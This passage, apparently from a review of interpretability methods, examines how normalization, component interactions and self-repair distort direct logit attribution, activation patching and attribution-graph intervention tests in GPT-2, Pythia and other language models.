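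In GPT-2 Small, $W_U$ maps about a dozen directions almost to zero, which is surprising because it has only 768 numbers from which to produce 50,257 logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. The directions may partly result from dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. Of two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had more pronounced directions of this kind.

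Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has the same hedging effect as the invented example. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues studied it on 100-token passages that appear twice in a row. During the second copy, induction heads make the next token easy to predict, and neuron 2378 becomes more active. When the researchers kept its activation from rising above its average on the first copy, output entropy fell by up to 70%. On repeated phrases in ordinary text, it fell by up to 20%.

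The induction heads help to activate the neuron. Forcing the strongest head to attend only to the first token reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average output during repetition left the activation near 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond much more to a general signal that the text is repeating than to the particular token the head has copied.

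A neuron like this would be useful in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, since the second "Aunt" might introduce a different aunt. But an attribution graph for the "Sally" logit would show only a very weak edge from it, and pruning would probably remove the neuron.

### The error in direct logit attribution

Most attention heads both write to the logits and change the denominator. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how far direct logit attribution goes wrong for such heads. If $r$ is the final residual stream vector and $c$ is what one head added to it, they define the head's direct effect as

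$$\text{DE}(c)=\text{LN}(r)\,W_U-\text{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

The second term recomputes the denominator without the head. Direct logit attribution, or DLA, uses the cached one:

$$\text{DLA}(c)=\text{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)\,W_U$$

They compared the two for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute difference was 49.07% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.92% to 66.10%. In a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned without changing its architecture, the figure was 57.85%, with an interval that overlaps the first. In a copy from which they had removed LayerNorm, it was exactly zero, because the two formulas are the same when the denominator is constant.

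Subtracting one formula from the other shows where the error comes from. Let $S$ be the denominator with the head and $S'$ the denominator without it. Treating the rest of the normalization step as part of $W_U$,

$$\text{DE}(c)-\text{DLA}(c)=\frac{(r-c)\,W_U}{S}\left(1-\frac{S}{S'}\right)$$

This is the pure indirect effect through the denominator. The fraction on the left is the logit that all the other components produce together. It is usually much larger than one head's contribution, so even a tiny change in the denominator matters. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which one head supplied 0.5, and the denominator is 2% larger with the head than without it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the smaller denominator scales up to 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the 0.5 that direct logit attribution predicts.

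Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that removing a head usually shrinks the denominator, perhaps because heads often write in the same direction as other components. They examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text shrank the denominator on 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero shrank it on all of them. Across many layers of several models, the change in the denominator made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as an indication that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate, partly because they had to cap the percentages for individual tokens at 0 and 100.

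Rushing and Nanda's results also suggest caution about the 49%. Baroni and colleagues subtract the head's entire output, which amounts to setting it to zero, and Rushing and Nanda found that this kind of ablation changes the norm most. Because it can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, they suggest freezing LayerNorm during ablations. If the aim is to learn what the head does on real text, some of the "error" may come from the ablation.

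The size of the error also depends on the score. Researchers often attribute the gap between two logits instead of a single logit. If the gap in the example is 2 points and the head supplies 0.5 of them, removing the head leaves 1.5 × 1.02 = 1.53. The true change is 0.47, so direct logit attribution is off by only about 6%. The 49% error is for a single logit and is a poor guide to the error for gaps.

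Another defence of direct logit attribution is that researchers often need only a ranking of heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the final rescaling is about the same for every head at a given token, so it changes the sizes of their scores but not their order. The paper treats the effect of later attention and MLP layers on a head's output as a more serious problem, at least for early heads. The argument about order holds when the scale is frozen, because the scale is then the same number for all heads. But each head changes the denominator by a different amount, and accounting for this could change their order.

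Stolfo et al. and Baroni et al. define "direct effect" differently. Stolfo et al. treat the denominator as the mediator, so their direct effect excludes any change in it. Baroni et al. exclude only effects that pass through later components, so their direct effect includes the denominator's response. The neuron in the first example has a direct effect of 0 by the first definition and −1 by the second. Rushing and Nanda, like Stolfo et al., measure direct effects at the original scale. By that definition, direct logit attribution makes no error, and the 49% measures an effect that the method isn't meant to include. The figure matters to someone who wants to know how the output would change without the head.

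### Models without normalization

In their main result, however, Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm denominator from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the models still worked.

Removing all the denominators at once breaks the model, so they fine-tuned it on web text while replacing one denominator at a time with a constant equal to its average value, training a little before the next. They started with the MLP layers, then moved to the inputs to the query and key, the inputs to the values, and the final normalization. They also added a penalty to the loss to keep the scale of the residual stream similar at every position. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

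On held-out web text, the resulting models had losses 0.014 to 0.067 higher than those of models with ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL's loss, for example, was 2.505 instead of 2.480. Training for longer did not close the gap. Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modeling.

They also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching. Researchers had blamed normalization for many of its errors, because of the vanishing gradients that Ali and colleagues also found. On 480 prompts where the model must predict who receives an object, the approximation was no better without normalization, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082. Most of the error must therefore come from other nonlinear steps, such as attention and the MLP layers. Freezing normalization is probably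 a smaller simplification than freezing attention, at least on this task.

In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three entropy neurons (which Baroni and colleagues call confidence neurons) reduced the entropy of the output by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalization, the same three neurons still had large weights and still wrote in the directions that $W_U$ ignores, but ablating them changed nothing. This is strong evidence that they work through the normalization denominator.

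The models without normalization were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, which is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first number as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests a misprint.)

Losing the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this overconfidence. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had normalization, its entropy matched that of the version without normalization, but its loss still differed by about 0.06. Fine-tuning may contribute too. In GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy from 2.396 to 2.358, while fine-tuning that removed normalization lowered it only to 2.381. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL also shifted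 its confidence in the opposite direction to the shift in the smaller models.

These findings are compatible with the small increase in loss. Average loss is a poor measure of a mechanism that matters mainly when the model is confidently wrong, because that happens on only a minority of tokens. In an extreme case, GPT-2 XL without normalization had an average loss of 130 on one collection of texts, compared with 2.44 for the original model, although the medians were almost the same. The difference came from three texts containing tabs and other control characters that were missing from the fine-tuning data. On some tokens, the loss exceeded a million. Normalization limits the length of the vector that reaches $W_U$, and so the size of the logits, which are otherwise unbounded.

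A model that can learn to work without normalization may still have been using it before. The fine-tuned models differ internally from the originals. For example, the residual stream at the first token of GPT-2 Medium normally grows to a norm of about 3,600, but without normalization it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token falls from 55% to 45%. Direct logit attribution is exact in the fine-tuned models, but their computation is slightly different from that of the originals.

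### Larger and more recent models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found entropy neurons in the newer models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. They tested whether these neurons discourage copying, using prompts that state something false and then ask for it again, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Mean ablation of the neurons changed the source of the answer in only 0.1–1.0% of cases, but this was a larger effect than ablating at least 91% of random neuron sets of the same size. Most of the models shifted towards copying the false statement. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge changed to match the prompt.

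The changed answers in Llama-3-8B must come from the entropy neurons' small direct effects on the logits, not from the RMSNorm denominator. The model always gave its top-ranked token, these neurons are in the last layer, and RMSNorm has no shift, so a new denominator would rescale all the logits and keep their order. Entropy neurons therefore don't act only through normalization, and the part of their effect that direct logit attribution can detect sometimes decides the answer.

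Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, asked whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. In the Llama and Mistral models they compared, the base and chat versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so they concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference. But they compared only weights, and further training could change how often a neuron activates. They also considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, whereas Tighidet and colleagues found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have relatively small weights.

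The evidence for somewhat larger models is only indirect. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that the norm of the residual stream rises with the entropy of the output in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Models that lower their confidence by increasing the denominator would show this correlation, but other causes could also produce it. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) froze the final denominator in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. The main effect it measured stayed positive in Qwen2.5 and negative in Llama 3.2, so the final denominator did not determine the effect's direction.

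All this concerns the final denominator, but there is also one before every attention and MLP layer. These earlier denominators can affect more than confidence because the layers after them are nonlinear. For example, a larger denominator before an attention layer shrinks the queries and keys, which spreads the attention more evenly. Freezing these denominators is also one suspected reason why replacement models mispredict the sizes of intervention effects.

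*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied heads in GPT-2 Small that contribute more when other heads are disabled. With every LayerNorm denominator frozen, these heads kept 81% of their increase, so LayerNorm rescaling accounts for only a small part of it.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) deleted a few very large coordinates from the residual stream vectors that certain attention layers read. In a model with 340 million parameters, the average score on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% when the normalization denominator could change in response, and to 15.2% when it was frozen. The shrinking denominator therefore caused over 40% of the damage. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the score after deletion was higher when the denominator could change (28.9%) than when it was frozen (22.3%). Freezing the denominator would therefore understate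 the damage in the smaller model and overstate it in the larger one.

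## Interactions and backup between components

Some interpretability methods freeze attention or normalization while the input changes. Many experiments instead change one component, such as an attention head, and keep the network's input the same. The result depends on what the rest of the network is doing and on how later components respond, and either can make an important head look unimportant.

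### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that doesn't repeat. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

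Their circuit, the set of components responsible for the behavior, contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads do the same with help from previous token heads. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they avoid "John". The name movers therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

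To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced each chosen head's output with its average over prompts that have the same wording but three unrelated names. When they knocked out all three name movers this way, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest direct influence after the knockout and called them backup name movers, although only four closely resemble name movers.

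The finished circuit reproduces 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it is knocked out. But a search for counterexamples found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 points apart.

### Patching in two directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the same task to study activation patching. They paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one in which all the names are different. As described earlier, noising pastes a head's corrupted output $M(a')$ into the clean run, and denoising does the opposite:

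$$\text{noising: } Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))=\text{PIE}+\text{INT}$$

$$\text{denoising: } Y(a',M(a))-Y(a')=\text{PIE}$$

Noising is the more common choice, and the survey by Mueller and colleagues defines a component's indirect effect that way.

The two results differ because the residual stream carries information around every component. Call the head's output $h$ and the rest of the stream, including what the other heads in its layer add, $r$, or the bypass. With a prime for corrupted values and $\Psi$ for the computation that turns the sum into a logit difference,

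$$\text{INT}=\Psi(r+h)-\Psi(r'+h)-\Psi(r+h')+\Psi(r'+h')$$

If $\Psi$ were linear, the four terms would cancel. In a transformer, $\Psi$ contains all the later attention, MLP and normalization steps, so the terms usually don't cancel.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction depends on distance and curvature. Let $\delta_M=h-h'$ be how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, and $\delta_B=r-r'$ how far it moves the bypass. Then

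$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,\qquad |\text{INT}|\le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, $\bar H$ is its average over the region between the four runs, and the maximum is over the same region. The earlier example of a head that outputs attention weight × value is the simplest case of this formula, because the mixed second derivative of a product is 1.

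### Why similar prompts hide interaction

The bound contains the product of two distances: how far the corrupted prompt moves the head and how far it moves the bypass. Halving both distances reduces the bound to a quarter or less. With very similar prompts, noising and denoising should therefore give nearly the same effect, even if the components interact strongly on other inputs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all the heads of a model by each measure and correlating the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI with unrelated names was only 0.15.

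Similar wording doesn't guarantee a small interaction, because the bound depends on distances between activations. The gender-bias task that Vig and colleagues introduced also changes a single word, and its correlation was 0.603.

The correlation gives every head the same weight, including heads that do almost nothing, so a low value doesn't show that the rankings disagree about the heads that matter. But it does mean that a study may find no interaction because of the prompts it used. The choice of model can have the same effect. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, which keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs.

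### Interaction in the IOI circuit

The averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts with unrelated names show that the two rankings also disagree about important heads:

| Group | Heads | PIE (denoising) | INT | PIE + INT (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
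| Duplicate token | 3 | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction | 4 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| Previous token | 2 | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.37 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |

The extreme case is head 9.9 (also written L9H9), a name mover. Pasting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. Removing that output from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction of −2.281 cancels most of the head's effect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the remaining 0.294 as its natural indirect effect (NIE), in VanderWeele's sense. Another name mover, head 9.6, ranks second of 144 by denoising and 142nd by noising.

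The negative name movers probably account for part of this. On the clean prompt, they respond to the name movers by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. When the name movers are removed, the negative name movers have less to counteract, and one of them, head 10.7, switches from hurting the right answer by 1.25 points to helping it by 0.27. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so the negative name movers can't attend to it, and almost nothing offsets the effect of head 9.9.

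Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their corrupted values lowers the logit difference by 3.68 points, which is less than the 4.75 points lost when only the 26 heads of the circuit are replaced. The full ablation does less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the gap. The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. With the circuit, they raise the logit difference by 1.44 points, but without it they lower it by about 1.08, so a single importance score for them would be wrong in one of the two situations.

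### Self-repair

In an ablation experiment, the cause is the component's own output and the mediators are all the components after it. The direct effect is what the component adds to the logits itself. The total effect also includes the responses of later components. Self-repair is the difference between the two when later components make up for the loss:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

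If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The backup name movers were an early sign of backup between components in one small model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for it in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

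In the examples in "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", removing an important attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

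McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because a model never encounters such damage in normal use, so robustness to it seems to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused it, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda extended the search in 2024 to single heads and ordinary text. In several families of models, self-repair partly made up for the loss of many late heads, but the amount varied enormously from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Besides the change in normalization described earlier, they found small sets of neurons that normally erase what a head writes and erase less once the head is gone. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation. Training can also strengthen self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*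 (2025), the self-repair of head 9.9 grew as GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on IOI.

### Backup or constant opposition

McGrath and colleagues describe two toy mechanisms that would produce the same ablation result. Let a component's value $x$ normally equal the input $u$, and let the output be

$$y=x+f(x,u)$$

In the erasure mechanism, $f=-x$. The later component always cancels the earlier one, so $y$ is zero before and after the ablation. In the repair mechanism, $f$ is zero when $x=u$ and equals $u$ otherwise, so the later component does nothing until the earlier one changes. Removing $x$ has a direct effect of $-u$ and a total effect of zero in both mechanisms, but only the repair mechanism contains a backup.

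The erasure mechanism is linear, so it involves no interaction. A direct effect can exceed a total effect because another path carries the same signal with the opposite sign. Self-repair, as researchers measure it, is therefore not by itself evidence of interaction.

A series of partial ablations can distinguish these mechanisms, which a single ablation can't do. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran such a series in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

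They set the core neurons to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's values on the two statements and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the original. At $\lambda=1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about the verdict, and at −1 it has its partner's value. At each setting they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. A dormant backup would contribute nothing at first and then switch on. They found something close to a straight line:

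$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights. These components oppose the core in the undamaged model, so they oppose it less when it is weakened.

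This may also explain why earlier measurements looked so noisy. Setting a neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda=2m/\Delta$, which differs for every pair of statements. A fixed relationship would look erratic if it were measured at a different, unplanned value of $\lambda$ for each prompt.

The argument for a single explanation of self-repair is broader than its evidence, which covers one task and one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because they promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test, all counterweights, followed the straight line, but the rule may not cover the other three.

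Opposition of this kind seems to be common in undamaged networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer before it had written. The cosine similarity between the two additions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in that model.

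### How much gets repaired

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair on IOI into parts that add up exactly. They set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero and used the equation

$$H=D-R-B-N$$

Here $D$ is the removed heads' direct contribution, and $H$ is how far the logit difference falls. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, in which heads like the negative name movers subtract less because there is less to subtract from. $B$ is the combined change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization.

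In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads caused 0.97 points of repair. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 points and the other components for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalization. Constant opposition and increased contributions from other heads and MLP layers can therefore both occur in the same model.

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 points and found that larger models repaired less of it. The model with 410 million parameters ended 0.05 points above its undamaged score, while the model with 12 billion parameters still lost 0.38 points. This is largely because the smaller model normally suppresses the right name much more (by 25% of its logit difference, compared with 5% in the larger model), so it has more suppression to release. Direct effects should therefore be a better guide to total effects in larger models, at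 least for this task. Nobody has shown that the trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters or holds for less artificial prompts.

A small net repair can hide strong responses from some heads. On a second set of prompts, the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.58 points after an ablation that removed 0.85 directly. The other heads' direct contributions rose by only 0.07 points in total. But when Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their original outputs, the loss grew to 0.88, so those heads had been preventing about 0.30 points of damage. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in other heads may have canceled most of this in the 0.07-point total, but they have not tested that.

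### Freezing the heads that compensate

Compensation also affects attempts to steer a model. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment described earlier, Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others.

They suggest in a note that this is the Hydra effect in attention, where a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. They didn't test this explanation. One test would be to check which unfrozen heads increased their attention to "Sally" and whether freezing only those heads gives the same result.

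Whatever the mechanism, an experiment that freezes the other heads' attention measures only the direct effect of the steering, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through changes in that attention. Letting those heads respond gives the total effect, which is what matters to someone who wants to change the behavior of a running model. In the earlier examples, freezing attention hid some of the prompt's influence. Here it prevents the other heads from counteracting the steering, so the experiment would overestimate how much a given amount of steering can do.

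### Whether to remove interaction or report it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard interaction as information about how components work together, and argue that researchers should report it next to the other scores. Even if noising mixes a component's own effect with its interactions, they argue against solving this by using denoising and ranking components by PIE alone.

The IOI circuit supports them on the first point, because ranking by PIE fails badly there, missing most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while PIE ranks only one of them that high, at 19th. PIE does better on the heads that noising undervalues. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

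These nine heads help determine which positions the name movers attend to. Restoring their signal in the corrupted run can only redirect attention among three unrelated names, none of which is "Mary" or "John", so the logit difference between those two hardly changes. As in the earlier example with attention weights and values, changing the routing has no effect if the content to be routed is missing. Ranking heads by PIE therefore tends to discard those that matter only for routing.

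Choosing more similar prompts makes noising and denoising nearly agree but doesn't solve the problem. When the corrupted prompt swaps "Mary" and "John", all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising as well, even though one of them, head 5.5, ranks second by noising when the names are unrelated. This is probably because swapping the names leaves the repeated name in the same positions, so the outputs of the heads that carry information about its position barely change.

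It is less clear what a particular INT value means. A negative INT could suggest that a head has a backup. To check this for the four backup heads that resemble name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured cross-interaction, which compares the damage from removing two groups of heads together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. All four heads have a negative INT, but removing the name movers barely changes how much three of them matter. The clearest backup is head 10.2, whose contribution by noising rises from 0.05 to 0.31 points once the name movers are removed, yet its INT is only −0.07.

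A positive INT is just as ambiguous. Both the induction heads and the negative name movers have one, but removing an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads less useful, because their signal no longer reaches the name movers, and the negative name movers less harmful. A single head's INT shows that its effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part.

Measuring cross-interaction can resolve that, and it also reveals backup outside attention. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. On this kind of prompt, removing one early MLP layer lowers the model's score by 0.374 points, and removing the next lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined (0.891), so each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

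The computation needed to search for such cases grows quickly with the number of components. Computing INT for one component takes one extra run per pair of prompts if a researcher already has the noising result and the two ordinary runs. But 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone form about 67 million groups. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already knew what the name movers did and removed all three at once.

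## How well fixed-part explanations predict interventions

An attribution graph implies predictions about interventions. If its strongest path to "DAG" starts at the features for "Digital", suppressing those features should lower the logit for "DAG". This prediction can fail because the transcoder computes something different from the MLP layers it replaces, or because the parts that the graph holds fixed respond to the intervention. Published tests of attribution graphs mostly measure the error that comes from the transcoder.

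### Tests of attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues first tested whether their graphs identify the features that matter for the output. On 20 prompts, they ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A feature's combined influence, which counts all its paths to the output, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the logit, which in turn predicted it better than the feature's activation alone.

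The researchers then tested pairs of features, again on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in the graph, recorded the change in the activation of every later feature, and divided it by that later feature's original activation. Influence scores have no sign, so the researchers compared them only with the sizes of these changes. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72, and few pairs had a large influence score and no effect, or the reverse. Because the comparison ignored sign, it could not detect a feature that excites another in the graph but inhibits it in the model.

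The broadest test compared the real model with the local replacement model, the copy that a graph describes. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the residual stream of both models at one token position, then subtracted each model's activations without the change to measure its effect at every later layer. They tried random directions, encoder vectors and changes to earlier features, and consider the last the most realistic. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

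These two numbers show what kind of error the copy makes at first. If $c$ is the cosine similarity and $k$ is the length of the copy's effect divided by the length of the real one, the squared error relative to the real effect is

$$1+k^2-2kc$$

With $c=0.8$, the error can't go below 0.36, whatever the length. An error of 0.4 therefore comes almost entirely from direction, at least judging from averages.

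Over later layers, the directions of a perturbation's effects in the copy and the original model gradually diverge, but the copy's magnitudes become very inaccurate. Larger transcoders have worse magnitude errors, even though they reconstruct the model's normal activations more accurately. Reconstruction accuracy on ordinary text is evidently a poor guide to how the copy responds to perturbations.

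Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the mismatch in magnitudes between the copy and the real model. In the real model, the denominators grow with the residual stream and so damp a large change. In the copy they stay fixed, so an overshoot in one layer can feed into the next. Freezing the real model's denominators as well would test this idea. If it is right, the magnitudes should then agree much better.

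Results from an image generator also suggest that the sizes of effects are harder to predict than their rankings. Mazur and colleagues ablated single features in the original FLUX.1 model and compared the effects with the influence predicted by their graphs. Among pairs of features with similar predicted influence, the real effects could differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Why the direct edges pass

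In all these tests, Ameisen and colleagues also held the real model's attention patterns at their original values, so the results can't show how much the graphs miss by freezing attention. A feature that acts only by changing attention patterns has no influence in the graph and no effect in the experiment, so it counts as agreement in the correlation of 0.72.

Agreement between prediction and intervention is closest to automatic for direct edges, because the intervention repeats the calculation that produced the edge. An edge is the source's activation multiplied by fixed weights, including attention weights. In the earlier invented example, an edge of 8 points ran through two heads with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1. If a researcher sets the source to zero while the heads keep those weights, the target's input must fall by 8, apart from any change in normalization. Ameisen and colleagues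 acknowledge that with attention frozen, direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that some choices of layer guarantee confirmation.

Their experiments can test a chain of effects. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the score of a token. Suppressing A lowers B more or less by construction. Whether C and the token's score then fall too depends on the real MLP layers, so that part of the prediction could fail.

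Ameisen and colleagues focused their case studies on prompts where attention was not central to the computation, so their success is little evidence of how well their method works on prompts where attention is central.

### Constrained and iterative patching

Suppressing a cross-layer feature is difficult because the feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3. Removing its contribution at layer 2 already changes what the real layer 3 computes, so also removing its contribution at layer 3 may count the same effect twice.

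Constrained patching avoids this by calculating all the altered MLP outputs in advance, from the original run. The researcher forces these values on the model over a chosen range of layers, so the intervention can't set off further changes in the MLP outputs within that range. MLPs after the range compute as usual. A test of the chain from A to C needs a range that ends before B writes its output, because otherwise the forced values overwrite B's response.

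The acronym prompt is a test of this. The "Analytics" features affect "DAG" mostly through letter features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to stay steady as they extended the range towards layer 13, and to weaken once the range included the letter features.

In iterative patching, the features inside the range change in response to the intervention. This captures the whole chain of effects, but the transcoder calculates the responses, and its errors build up as it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Constrained patching is better for checking a particular link against the real MLPs, and iterative patching is better for estimating a feature's full effect. Neither captures effects on attention unless the researcher also lets the attention patterns change.

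Even when intervention results match a graph, they usually match only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues changed whole groups of features at once and used the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero. For example, reversing the sign of the "say A" group in the acronym prompt hardly changed the logit, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength.

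In their arithmetic example, the graph predicted which part of the answer would change but not what would replace it. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 to "36+59=". When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, it answered 98, keeping the tens digit and changing the last digit, as the graph predicts. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first result, since 9+9 ends in 8, but it would have given 92 in the second case.

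The public library *circuit-tracer* uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching and a version limited to direct effects. Hanna and colleagues demonstrate it with two case studies on Gemma-2 2B. In the first, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features to 10 times their usual activation, using constrained patching in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. In the second, they turned off features for Spanish, and the model continued a Spanish sentence in English.

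These are strong interventions with results that are easy to recognize. Hanna and colleagues give no statistics on how closely predicted effects match measured ones, and they don't say whether attention stayed frozen. They list tracing from attention patterns among possible additions to the library.

### When gradients through attention mislead

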